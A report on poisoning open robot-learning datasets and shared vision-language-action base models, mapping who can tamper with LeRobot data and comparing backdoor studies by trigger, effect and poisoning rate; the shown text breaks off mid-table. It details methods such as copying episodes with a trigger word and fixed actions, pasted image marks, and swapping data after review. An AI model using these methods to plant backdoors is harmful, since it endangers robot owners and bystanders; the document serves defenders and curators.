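# Data poisoning of open robotics datasets and shared pre-trained robot models

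## How robots learn from shared data and models, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. In robotics, the training data are mostly recordings of people steering a robot through a task. Thousands of hobbyists, laboratories and companies now publish such recordings, and models trained on them, on the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone with an account can upload files. Other people use these recordings and models to train their own robots, usually without knowing who made them. Someone who adds a few altered recordings to a shared dataset may therefore affect how other people's robots behave.

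### How an arm learns to place a brick

A hobbyist might want a small robot arm to pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square. The arm in this example is an SO-101, an open design that costs about €225 according to *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Hugging Face's open-source software for recording robot data and training robots. Bühler and Schutera (2026) used this arm and task to test a poisoning attack in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, and the details here come from their set-up.

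The hobbyist first records demonstrations by moving a second arm, the leader, by hand while the SO-101 copies the movement. Each recording, called an episode, contains camera video, joint states, actions and a written instruction such as "Place the blue Lego on the black square". Bühler and Schutera recorded 400 episodes of 15 seconds each, with one camera about 60 centimetres above the workspace and another on the robot's wrist. They trained on 320 episodes and held back 80 for testing.

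The hobbyist uses these episodes to train a policy, the model that turns what the robot senses into its next actions, through imitation learning. For each recorded moment, the training software gives the model the images, the joint positions and the instruction, then adjusts the model so that its output moves closer to what the demonstrator did next. Cadene and colleagues note that this method is practical because nobody has to write a formula that scores good and bad behaviour. But without such a formula, training treats every recorded action as correct, so poisoned data can teach the policy a harmful action as readily as a useful one.

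The policy in this example is a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning that it takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. In Bühler and Schutera's set-up it also takes the current joint state:

policy(wrist image, overhead image, instruction, joint state) = [a₁, a₂, …, aₙ]

Each a is a set of six numbers, the target positions for the arm's joints and gripper. The whole list is called an action chunk. SmolVLA, the small VLA that Bühler and Schutera trained, produces chunks of 50 actions. In the real-arm tests reported in *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025), the robot finished each chunk before it took new pictures. At 30 actions a second, the arm moves for roughly 1.7 seconds without new pictures, so one bad output can move it some distance.

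SmolVLA has 450 million adjustable numbers, and hobbyists rarely train a model of that size from scratch. They download a base model, which is a pre-trained model published for others to adapt, and continue training it on their own smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning. To make the SmolVLA base model, Shukor and colleagues started with an existing model that had learned from images and text, and added a component of about 100 million numbers that produces the actions. They then trained that component on 22,900 episodes from 481 datasets that users had uploaded to the Hub. For each real-world task, they recorded only 50 demonstrations for fine-tuning.

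Pre-training on community data from strangers raised average success from 51.7% to 78.3% across three tasks on the SO-100, the predecessor of the SO-101. Success rose from 40% to 90% on stacking cubes and from 35% to 70% on sorting, but fell from 80% to 75% on simple pick-and-place, a typical hobbyist task.

Some users also rely on other people's recordings for fine-tuning. *Pi0.5 Action Expert Adaptation for SO-100/101 Multi-Task Manipulation*, by the Hub user justinstrong, describes adapting Pi0.5, a base model from the company Physical Intelligence, with 10,155 episodes from 186 contributors and no new recordings. Anyone who downloads the result depends on Physical Intelligence, those 186 contributors and the person who combined their recordings.

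### What a LeRobot dataset contains

Most of the data discussed in this report is in Hugging Face's LeRobotDataset format. The *LeRobotDataset v3.0* documentation describes a dataset as tables, videos and metadata, and the training software uses nearly all of this data.

| Part | Contents | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tables (Parquet files) | Joint states, actions and timestamps, frame by frame | States are an input; actions are the answer to imitate |
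| Videos (MP4 files) | Images from each camera | Input |
| Task list | Written instructions, each with a number | Text input for a VLA |
| Episode records | Length, task and position of each episode in the shared files | Show which rows and frames belong together |
| Statistics | Mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each feature | Put states and actions on a common scale |
| Schema (info.json) | Features, frame rate, file locations | Lets the software find and interpret the rest |
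| Dataset card (README) | Description for human readers | None |

The parts that matter most for poisoning are the actions, the images and the instructions. The instructions are easy to underrate because they take up little space. Hugging Face (2026), in a guide for companies that release robot data, points out that these instructions end up in the prompt of every policy trained on them. The format stores each instruction once and refers to it by number, so changing one line of the task list changes the instruction for every episode with that number.

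Software commonly uses the statistics to rescale an action a to (a − mean) ÷ standard deviation before training, and reverses the calculation when the robot runs. An error in the statistics largely cancels out if both steps use the same wrong figure, but if they use different figures, every movement comes out the wrong size.

Version 3 of the format packs many episodes into each file, whereas version 2 gave each episode its own file. Someone who opens a video file directly therefore sees many episodes joined together, and only the episode records show where one ends and the next begins. These records are sometimes wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. For example, justinstrong found community datasets whose metadata listed more frames than the tables contained.

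The Hub keeps the history of a dataset repository as a series of revisions. Each revision is a fixed version of the repository's contents, identified by a hash, a short code computed from those contents, so a user can state exactly which data went into a policy. Hugging Face also offers Storage Buckets, which Palma (2026), in *The physical-AI data loop*, recommends for data still being collected because new files overwrite old ones. LeRobot can train directly from a bucket, even though buckets have no revisions to identify the data used.

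### How much shared robot data there is

AI World's *From the bottom to the top* (2025) counted 1,145 robotics datasets on the Hub in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025, excluding those with fewer than 200 downloads. Hugging Face's spring survey (2026) repeated those figures and ranked robotics as the largest dataset category, well ahead of text generation, which had around 5,000. Palma put the number at 60,000 by mid-2026 but mentions no download threshold, so that figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones. According to 杨's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026), the autumn survey found 15 times as many robotics datasets as a year earlier and ranked robotics second, behind text generation. The surveys presumably count or rank categories differently, but they all show the number of robotics datasets rising.

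However, the number of datasets is a poor guide to the amount of data. Cadene and colleagues broke down the openly shared datasets by robot. The SO-100 and SO-101 accounted for 9,126 datasets but only about 137,000 episodes, some 15 per dataset. The Panda, a far more expensive arm common in research laboratories, had 588 datasets with 927,000 episodes. So a user who wants a lot of hobbyist data has to draw on many small uploads, each with its own author. There are also large single-source releases, such as the 40,543 episodes from the company Scale AI that Choghari, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) announced in *FineART*.

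Individual uploads are small, so curators combine many contributors' datasets into single training sets, called pooled datasets. Hugging Face has released three from LeRobot users. The figures for the first two come from Hugging Face's *VLAb*, a software kit for repeating SmolVLA's pre-training, and those for the third come from its dataset page, *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*.

| Release | Datasets | Contributors | Episodes | Hours |
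|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 128 | 55 | 11,100 | 46.9 |
| Version 2 | 340 | 117 | 6,300 | 46.6 |
| Version 3 | 791 | 235 | 50,622 | 251.5 |

Version 3 covers 46 robot types, but 575 of its 791 datasets come from the SO-100 and SO-101 family. Ten accounts supplied 270 datasets, about a third. One of those accounts belongs to a worldwide hackathon, so an account doesn't always represent one person. justinstrong counted 1,916 episodes of one chess-piece task from a single contributor. Hugging Face started with 851 datasets and removed some for technical faults such as missing video, but its page doesn't mention any search for tampering.

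The exact data used to train the SmolVLA base model is harder to identify than it should be. Versions 1 and 2 together contain 468 datasets and about 17,400 episodes, while the SmolVLA paper reports 481 datasets and 22,900 episodes. VLAb offers only "almost exact datasets", although Shukor and colleagues list the datasets they used in an appendix. Provenance is the record of who made a dataset or model, what they made it from, and what has changed since. SmolVLA's record is better than most but still has a gap of several thousand episodes.

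Open X-Embodiment (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), the best-known pooled dataset from research laboratories, combines 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. It contains more than a million recorded robot movements on 22 kinds of robot, and the release includes trained models. The contributors are identifiable institutions, which makes anonymous tampering less likely than on an open upload site. But pooling on this scale makes odd data harder to recognise. O'Neill and colleagues converted the files to a common format without aligning the robots' coordinate systems, and they warn that the same action numbers may produce very different motions on different robots.

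### Poisoning, backdoors and how to measure them

Data poisoning is a deliberate attack, unlike ordinary bad data, which can also spoil a policy. Shukor and colleagues found carelessly labeled community datasets, some with only "Hold" or "Up" as the instruction and others with no instruction.

Some poisoning makes a policy worse at everything. A more troublesome kind plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, an object, an image pattern or an arm position. Bühler and Schutera used an unusual word. They copied clean episodes, added the word to each copy's instruction, froze the camera view at its first frame and replaced every action with one fixed arm position. With three such episodes in the training set, the policy still placed the brick about as often as before when given normal instructions, but moved to the fixed position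 when the word appeared.

That attacker needed a way to add episodes to the training set, but no access to the robot or the training software. The poisoned episodes showed the victim's own arm, table and brick, an advantage a stranger might not have. They also went into the fine-tuning data, so the result does not show whether a backdoor planted earlier, in a pooled dataset used to train a base model, would survive a user's later fine-tuning.

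Three quantities recur in studies of such attacks.

**Poisoning rate** = poisoned episodes ÷ all episodes in the training set

In Bühler and Schutera's work, three poisoned episodes and 320 clean ones give a poisoning rate of 3 ÷ (320 + 3), or 0.93%. The rate means little without knowing the training set, since the same three episodes would make up about 0.006% of community version 3. Experiments would have to show whether an attack depends on the rate or on the number of poisoned episodes.

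**Clean success rate** = successful trials without the trigger ÷ all trials without the trigger

Bühler and Schutera counted a trial as successful if the brick reached the square within 30 seconds. The success rate stayed near 50% with and without poisoning, but they ran only 30 trials per condition. With that few trials, a policy that truly succeeds half the time could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68%, so they might have missed a modest loss of skill. Scores from different papers also aren't directly comparable. Shukor and colleagues, for example, gave half a point for grasping an object and half for placing it, which makes their percentages more generous than all-or-nothing scoring.

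**Attack success rate** = triggered trials that produce the attacker's result ÷ all triggered trials

"The attacker's result" may mean a specific movement or any failure at the task, and the second definition can greatly overstate how well an attack works. Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned policy succeeded in only 27.8% of trials when the strange word appeared in its instruction, presumably because it had not been trained on anything like it. If any failure counted as a success for the attacker, this policy would show an attack success rate of 72% despite having no backdoor. Readers need to know both the definition and how a clean policy reacts to the same trigger.

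### Data, weights and code

Poisoned episodes are one kind of harmful material a stranger can share. They have no effect until someone trains a policy on them. Before then, a person can at least play the videos, read the instructions and plot the actions. After training, the effect is in the policy, and deleting the dataset does not remove it.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever publishes a base model controls all of them. They can train on poisoned data in private, or edit the weights directly, and upload only the finished file. The SmolVLA file, for example, is about a gigabyte of numbers, with no training episodes to inspect. A tampered model may still perform well on ordinary tasks, as one did in Bühler and Schutera's test.

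Unlike poisoned data, hostile code attacks the computer first. Some model file formats can carry instructions that run as soon as software opens the file, and many repositories include scripts for the user to run. justinstrong's repository, for example, contains several Python programs and asks anyone repeating the work to modify LeRobot's source code. This is normal practice among researchers, and nothing suggests that these programs are harmful, but anyone who follows such directions gives a stranger's software full access to their files. Malicious code could steal passwords or replace a sound policy with another, without needing a trigger or a training run. The Parquet, MP4 and JSON files in a LeRobot dataset are meant to hold data rather than programs, so a malware scan can pass a dataset full of poisoned episodes. A model file can attack the computer when opened, even if the model was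 trained on clean data.

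## Mapping where an attacker could tamper with shared data or models

To judge whether someone could have poisoned a policy, a user needs to know who was able to change the files it came from. A practical way to find out is to start at the robot and work backwards. Write down the policy the robot runs, then the base model and datasets that went into it, then whatever went into those, until the record runs out. For the brick-placing arm, the main chain looks like this:

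community contributors → pooled dataset → SmolVLA base model → fine-tuning on the owner's episodes → policy on the arm

SmolVLA started from an existing model of images and text, so another branch joins at the base model. The user then notes beside each arrow who can change the files at that point and which revision the next person used.

| Role | What this person can change | Who receives the change |
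|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Their own dataset | Anyone who trains on it or pools it |
| Pooled-dataset curator | Choice of datasets, instructions, statistics, merged files | Everyone who trains on the pool |
| Host | Any stored file or account | Every downloader |
| Base-model publisher | Training data, training code and weights | Everyone who fine-tunes the model |
| Re-uploader or converter | A copy under another name or in another format | Users of that copy |
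| Fine-tuner | Data mix, training code, final weights | Every robot that runs the policy |
| Deployer | Installed files, instructions, cameras, the arm's starting position | Their own robot |

One organisation can fill several roles. Hugging Face hosts the files, released the pooled community datasets and provides the SmolVLA base model, so an intruder there might reach all three.

The map should also show who can get near the running robot, since someone may have to supply the trigger. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the arm's starting position as the trigger and imagined a maintenance technician setting it during calibration. That attacker needs access to both the training data and the robot. If the trigger is a common household object, though, the owner might activate the backdoor by accident.

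### Submitting poisoned episodes

An attacker's simplest route is to upload a poisoned dataset and wait for someone to use it. This doesn't require a robot, since Bühler and Schutera's method works on copies of existing recordings. Watching the videos may not expose the tampering, because the poisoned demonstrations in *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) look the same as successful ones.

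*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), attributes this weakness to VLAs learning from demonstrations by many, possibly unvetted, sources. Its claim that text-only language models have no direct equivalent seems overstated, because language and image models learn from web pages that anyone can edit or buy. Research on those models explains how an attacker can change data after somebody has checked it.

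### Changing data after a review

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could alter a training set, an ability that most poisoning researchers assume the attacker has. Both depend on the delay between one person checking the data and another using it.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes a method called split-view poisoning. The publishers of large image datasets such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, released only a list of web addresses and captions. Users downloaded the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names had expired, and anyone could buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. The curator and the user would then have different data from the same list. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or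 roughly 40,000 images, would have cost $60 a year. A budget of $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05%.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether people still downloaded from these lists. They bought expired domains listed in ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues' other method, frontrunning poisoning, targets datasets built from periodic snapshots. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, but language model developers train on copies made on fixed dates. The copying software went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page shortly before it was copied. Editors would repair the live page, but the snapshot would keep the bad version. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into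 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot, although they expected editing limits and blocked accounts to lower the real figure.

These measurements describe the web datasets of 2022 and 2023. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the image datasets added a hash for each picture, so that a downloader can discard any file that has changed. Resizing or re-encoding a picture also changes its hash, so the check rejects harmless changes too. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

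Robot datasets on the Hub largely avoid that drawback because the Hub stores the files itself and gives every revision a hash. But the split-view problem returns if a curator reviews a repository and the training script later downloads it by name alone, which normally fetches the latest version. A contributor could upload good episodes, wait for the review, and then replace them. Recording the reviewed revision and downloading that one prevents the switch, though this isn't possible for data in Storage Buckets.

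Frontrunning could happen wherever a curator announces a collection date, such as the end of a hackathon. A contributor could swap in altered episodes just before the deadline and restore the clean ones afterwards. Pinning the dataset to that revision would then preserve the poisoned version, so the curator has to inspect the copy that will go into training rather than the live repository. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each snapshot back while trusted editors make corrections. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A delay would help much less with robot data unless somebody inspects new uploads during that time.

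### Taking over an account or a name

Split-view poisoning works because people keep trusting an address after its owner has changed, and accounts have the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have bought lapsed domains to take over the email addresses on them. If a small robotics company closed and its domain lapsed, whoever bought the domain might be able to receive password-reset messages for the company's Hub account and then publish a new revision of a dataset that people already trusted.

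Compromising a single account could affect many datasets, since ten accounts supplied about a third of the datasets in Hugging Face's third community release. An attacker who took over an account could harm users who later downloaded the newest version, but could not alter copies that curators had already made or revisions that users had already pinned.

An attacker can also imitate a real account without compromising it, for example by using a name one letter away from a known laboratory's. If a host lets someone register a name after its owner has deleted or renamed the account, old tutorials and scripts that use the name may also lead to the new owner's files. A fixed revision also helps here, because the new owner's repository would not contain the old hash, so the download should fail instead of silently delivering different files.

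None of this protects against an intruder who controls the host and can change both the files and the records about them. The section on opening downloaded files covers the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Altered base models and unofficial copies

The publisher of a base model can plant a backdoor before release, with no further action needed afterward. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with INFUSE, an attack designed to survive the user's own fine-tuning.

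Users may trust the original publisher and overlook whoever made the copy they downloaded. People re-upload models in other file formats or in smaller versions for cheaper hardware, and they convert datasets from one version of the LeRobot format to another. Even an honest conversion changes the file's hash, so users can't verify the copy by comparing hashes. Users can avoid relying on whoever made the copy by downloading the original and converting it themselves. Otherwise, they have to compare the contents, for example by checking that the actions and instructions in a converted dataset match the source.

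### World models that generate robot data

Some developers add synthetic episodes to their recordings using a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. One kind takes a few camera frames and a written instruction and generates a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. Another model then estimates the actions that would have produced that video, and the video and actions together form the synthetic episode.

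Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that one poisoned generator could produce many poisoned episodes and so affect policies whose developers never handled the original bad data. They base this on attacks against other generative models, not on a robot experiment.

Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, found that an attacker may not need to alter the generator. Their attacker supplies recordings of safe, competent demonstrations and changes only the video frames, by amounts meant to be too small to see. A policy trained directly on these recordings should behave normally, but a world model given the frames may generate a different task from the one requested.

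The test used Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a public world model from Nvidia, in simulated scenes where one object was dangerous to mishandle. In one scene, the user asked for a toy train in a gift box, and the attacker wanted a bomb there instead. The table gives the share of generated videos that showed the dangerous action, averaged over nine objects.

| Camera position | Altered frames, vague instruction | Altered frames, specific instruction | Unaltered frames |
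|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from the world model's training data | 42% | 26% | 1% |
| Same as in the training data | 15% | 4% | 1% |

Results for individual objects ranged from 0% to 100%, which the averages don't show. Specific instructions and familiar camera positions clearly helped, but whoever supplies the recordings chooses the camera position and the scene. Rathbun and colleagues also found that existing safety filters for world models were unreliable or useless against the attack without further adaptation.

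The researchers did not plant a backdoor in a VLA because the generated videos were too poor to train on, with objects appearing from nowhere or the gripper holding them in impossible ways. They did complete an attack on a much simpler policy, which learned a simulated navigation task by trial and error inside a different world model. After they altered 5% of the starting images, the policy still solved its task normally but took the attacker's chosen action when it saw the trigger. This route is therefore plausible but unproven for VLAs. It still belongs on the map because a developer who checks only the original recordings would miss it. The generated episodes need their own inspection and provenance records, including which recordings and world model version produced them.

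### Three levels of attacker access

Many papers call attacks "poisoning" even when the attacker does far more than submit data. Sorting attackers by what they can change makes the results easier to apply.

With **data-only access (level 1)**, the attacker supplies or alters episodes, and someone else trains the policy in the usual way. With **control of training (level 2)**, the attacker can also change how the policy learns, for example by making poisoned episodes count for more or by training parts of the model separately. A dishonest training service would have this access. With **control of published weights (level 3)**, the attacker can change a model in any way before release but has no influence over what users do with it afterwards.

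These levels describe what an attacker can change, which is separate from what they know. An attack is called "white-box" if the attacker can see the model's parameters. Anyone can see an open model's parameters, so a white-box attacker may still have data-only access. Rathbun and colleagues' attacker, for example, studies the public world model but can change only video frames.

| Study | Level | What the attacker changes | What else the attack needs |
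|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | 1 | Adds episodes to the fine-tuning data | A word in the instruction |
| Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DropVLA* | 1 | Alters a few fine-tuning episodes | A visual mark or object, or a phrase |
| Guo and colleagues | 1 | Alters fine-tuning episodes | Someone to set the arm's starting position |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA* | 1 | Alters 4% of the training episodes | An object in view and a phrase in the instruction |
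| Rathbun and colleagues | 1 | Alters video frames | A developer who feeds them into a world model |
| Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT* | 1 in one version | Training data; other versions adapt to greater access | A visual trigger |
| *BadVLA* (2025) | 2 | Training data, the error formula and the training procedure | A visual trigger |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | 2 | 1% of the episodes, and the training procedure | An object in the scene |
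| Zhou and colleagues | 3 | Base-model weights before release | An object in the scene |

Titles and labels can mislead. The full title of *ATAAT* describes a framework "against Backdoor Attacks", but the work presents an attack. *AttackVLA* classes all earlier VLA backdoors as data poisoning, including *BadVLA*, even though its attacker can rewrite the training procedure. Zhou and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, while *BadVLA* justifies it on the grounds that some customers pay others to train their models. Whether it is realistic depends on the user. A hobbyist who trains at home with unmodified software doesn't face this attacker, but a company that sends its recordings to an outside service might.

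An attacker who controls training as well as data can succeed far more often than one who can only poison the data. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang and colleagues controlled both. In simulation, with 1% of the data poisoned, their trigger made the robot complete the attacker's chosen task in 75% to 80% of trials, depending on the model. They also tested two earlier attacks that mix poisoned episodes into ordinary training, and these succeeded in only 8% to 18% of trials at the same 1%. A curator who sees "Only 1% Poisoning" in the paper's title might therefore wrongly conclude that one bad episode in a hundred is enough. However, completing a whole substitute task is a demanding goal, and Bühler and Schutera were able to make an arm stop working by poisoning data alone.

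In *DropVLA*, *AttackVLA*, and Bühler and Schutera's test, the researchers made the poisoned data from the victim's own training episodes. A curator or someone using a stolen account could do that, but an ordinary contributor to a pooled dataset can change only their own uploads. The results therefore apply most directly to attackers who can edit the final training set.

### Whether anyone has poisoned robot data in practice

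All the robot attacks in the table are researchers' own experiments. They show what is possible, but not whether anyone has poisoned a public robot dataset or model.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases of split-view poisoning in two image datasets by searching for websites whose owner and pictures had both changed since the dataset's release. In the smaller dataset they found one match, a domain reseller serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million images had changed, so they examined a sample of a few thousand websites and found nothing malicious. The search covered only this method of attack and ended in 2022.

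A similar search of the Hub could compare revisions made before and after an account changed hands. It would miss a contributor who uploaded poisoned episodes from the start, because there would be no clean version to compare against. Bühler and Schutera's clean policy failed about half the time, so the owner of such a robot could easily mistake a triggered failure for an ordinary one.

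## Estimating how much poisoned data is enough

A check on training data has to catch the smallest amount of poisoned data that works. Researchers have planted backdoors by poisoning from a single episode to 30% of the training set, and their results at low poisoning rates seem to contradict each other. Much of the difference comes from what the attacker wants the robot to do. One to three episodes have been enough to make a robot freeze or drop what it is holding. Making it complete a different task has usually taken far more poisoned data, or an attacker with more control than an ordinary contributor has.

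### One and three poisoned episodes among 320

The trigger-word test that Bühler and Schutera published in July 2026 comes closest to a hobbyist's situation. They first trained the SmolVLA base model on 320 clean episodes for 100,000 steps. They then trained three copies of the result for another 40,000 steps each, on the clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. They tested each copy on the brick task 120 times with the SO-101 arm, 30 times with a normal instruction and 90 times with the trigger word at the start, middle or end of the instruction.

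| Poisoned episodes | Poisoning rate | Success with a normal instruction | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 50% | 27.8% (25 of 90) |
| 1 | 0.31% | About 50% | 6.7% (6 of 90) |
| 3 | 0.93% | About 50% | 0% (0 of 90) |

The unpoisoned policy succeeded in 50% of runs without the strange word and 27.8% with it. The poison had a large effect even compared with the lower figure. With 90 runs per row, chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 25 successes to 6, let alone to none.

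One poisoned episode seems to have affected the policy differently from three. Bühler and Schutera also ran each policy on 80 held-out recordings and measured how far its output was from the demonstrator's joint positions. They rescaled the error so that 1 was the closest match in any condition and 0 the worst. With three poisoned episodes, the trigger word cut the score from about 0.94 to 0.17, which is consistent with the arm moving toward the attacker's fixed position. With one poisoned episode, the score stayed at 0.94, and the arm still moved roughly as it should but rarely placed the brick.

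A single poisoned episode achieved a 93% success rate if any robot failure counts as a successful attack, but probably achieved very little if the arm must go to the attacker's chosen position. A test that checks only for the attacker's movement could therefore miss the damage from one episode.

The poisoned episodes always had the trigger word at the start of the instruction. The policy trained on three of these episodes failed wherever the word appeared in the instruction, so a defender testing a suspicious word does not need to guess its position.

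The study's main weakness is that each row of the table describes a single trained policy. Training twice on the same data with different random choices produces two different policies, so 90 runs of one policy don't measure how often three poisoned episodes would produce a working backdoor. The policy also trained on poisoned episodes only in the last 40,000 steps, after it had learned the task. Training on clean and poisoned episodes together from the start might produce a weaker or stronger backdoor. Bühler and Schutera also tested only one word, one task, one model and one kind of arm.

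### A single episode that makes a robot drop things

Another attack worked at the same poisoning rate, 0.31%, with a different trigger. In *DropVLA*, Xu and colleagues taught a policy to open its gripper when a red dot appeared in the camera image. They used OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tasks. Their training set had 432 episodes, so the poison amounted to about one episode. In 98.7% of trials, the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the dot appearing. When no dot appeared, the poisoned policy succeeded about 99% as often as a clean one.

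Xu and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds, which shows how much the results can vary by chance. They also tried the word "carefully" as the trigger.

| Poisoning rate | Approximate poisoned episodes | Gripper opened: red dot | Gripper opened: word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 5 | 99.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.31% | 1 | 98.7% | 31.2% |

The averages for the trigger word are misleading. Their standard deviations are 57 and 53 percentage points at the two lower poisoning rates, and with three repeats, such a spread is possible only if the trigger worked almost every time or almost never in each repeat. It must have worked in two of the three repeats at 1.25% and in one at 0.31%. The same amount of poison can therefore plant a reliable backdoor in one training run and none in the next. The results for Bühler and Schutera's three policies, which also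 had a word as the trigger, could have depended on chance in the same way.

The red-dot result has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the dot's position. Xu and colleagues pasted the dot into the same corner of every image. When they moved it to the centre, the gripper opened in only 0.5% of trials. On a real Franka arm, they used a blue cube whose position in the camera's view shifted as the arm moved. Even with 4% of the episodes poisoned, the attack worked in just 20% of 200 trials. The one-episode figure is therefore good evidence about a simulated robot with a fixed mark in its image, but weak evidence about a real robot with a physical object as the trigger.

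TabVLA and DropVLA are versions of one paper, which its authors renamed and expanded under the same preprint number, though some papers discuss them as two attacks. *AttackVLA*, which shares most of its authors with *DropVLA*, reports the same 20% for TabVLA over 200 trials with a blue cube, the same arm and the same model. Both papers are almost certainly reporting the same experiment, so their figures should count as one result.

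### How the trigger and the effect change the result

The safety survey by Li and colleagues divides the effects of VLA backdoors into disruption, hijacking toward a goal and gradual drift. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot runs, illustrates some of these effects with a simulated task in which the robot should put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Under *BadVLA*'s attack, the robot moves away from the objects. Under DropVLA, it reaches for one of them, but its gripper opens. Under GoBA, it ignores both objects and carries away a box marked as toxic.

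Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) introduced GoBA in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*. They recorded new demonstrations in LIBERO with the toxic box in the scene. The written instruction stayed the same, but the demonstrator moved the box to the right-hand side of the table. They used five to six poisoned demonstrations for each task's 50 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 10%.

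With the box in view, π0, a model from Physical Intelligence, completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of trials, averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks. OpenVLA completed it in only 58.4%, but it failed its original task in 98.9% of trials, and in roughly a third or more it touched or lifted the box without delivering it. For the robot's owner, grabbing the wrong object would be nearly as bad as also delivering it where the attacker wanted.

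The trigger object can be very small. In a variant of the attack meant to make the robot move the instructed object to the wrong place, Zhou and colleagues shrank the trigger, a packet of cookies, to 0.1% of its normal volume. The attack worked in 52.0% of trials, about as often as with a full-sized packet. A person watching the videos might easily overlook something that small.

In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues introduce BackdoorVLA. This attack is also meant to make a model perform a whole substitute task, but it needs both an object in view and a phrase in the instruction. The table shows how often three models carried out the attacker's action sequence at different poisoning rates.

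| Model | 2% poisoned | 4% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 61% | 75% | 76% |
| SpatialVLA | 51% | 52% | 63% |
| π0-fast | 28% | 43% | 41% |

More poisoned data made the attack succeed more often, though not steadily. The averages also combine very different tasks. At a 2% poisoning rate, the attack on OpenVLA worked in 92% of trials on simple object-moving tasks. On LIBERO's long, multi-step tasks, it worked in 8% of trials at a 2% poisoning rate, 19% at 4% and 49% at 10%. The amount of poisoned data needed therefore depends on how hard the attacker's task is to learn, as does the number of honest demonstrations needed to teach a task.

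The phrase was a more reliable trigger than the object in *AttackVLA*, while *DropVLA* found images more reliable than words only at lower poisoning rates than *AttackVLA* tested. Averaged over the three models in *AttackVLA*, BackdoorVLA worked in 67% of trials with only the phrase, 46% with only the object and 58% with both. In *DropVLA*, the word did as well as the red dot at a 5% poisoning rate. Curators have no good reason to inspect only the videos or only the instructions.

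In State Backdoor, Guo and colleagues used the arm's starting position as the trigger and poisoned ten of the 100 episodes in each dataset. They tested five models on five tasks with a real SO-101 arm. Between 89.5% and 98.3% of triggered trials failed, depending on the model and task. They counted any failure as a success for the attacker, but their main comparison omits the failure rate of an unpoisoned policy starting from the same position. Bühler and Schutera's result with the strange word shows why that rate is needed.

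In most simulated tests, State Backdoor and *BadVLA*'s visual attack worked about equally often, but on the real arm the visual attack caused failures in only 54% to 76% of trials. Lighting and camera angle change how an object looks, while a joint position or a typed word reaches the policy almost unchanged. This would also explain why DropVLA did so much worse outside simulation.

Guo and colleagues found that poisoning also works better when the poisoned episodes are consistent. With SmolVLA, 89% to 92% of triggered trials failed when every poisoned episode reversed the normal movement, compared with 68% to 76% when the episodes showed random movements. The random movements also damaged the policy's ordinary performance. The consistency of Bühler and Schutera's fixed arm position may partly explain why three episodes were enough.

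Gradual drift is the hardest effect to see. *SilentDrift* exploits the fact that a policy receives no new images while it carries out a chunk of actions. Many policies describe each action as a small change from the current position, so errors within the chunk add up. If each of 50 actions were wrong by one millimetre in the same direction, the gripper would end up five centimetres off target, although no single action looked odd.

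The next table puts the attacks with comparable results together. "Result" means the effect in the third column.

| Attack | Trigger | Effect | Result in simulation | Result on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Word | Task fails | Not tested | 100% at 0.93% |
| DropVLA | Mark in the image, or a cube on the real arm | Gripper opens | 98.7% at 0.31% | 20% at 4% |
| State Backdoor | Arm's starting position | Task fails | 43–90% at 10% | 90–98% at 10% |
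| BackdoorVLA | Object and phrase | Different task | 43–75% at 4% | 50% at 4% |
| GoBA | Object | Different task | 58–97% at 10% | Not tested |

### Why results at 1% and 2% disagree

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang and colleagues retested two earlier attacks, GoBA and BackdoorVLA, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, and both did poorly. They tested four models, typically with five poisoned demonstrations out of 500, and also counted how often the robot failed its original task. The table gives the lowest and highest model averages, all with the trigger object in view.

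| Attack | Completed the attacker's task | Failed the original task |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean policy) | 0% | 6–32% |
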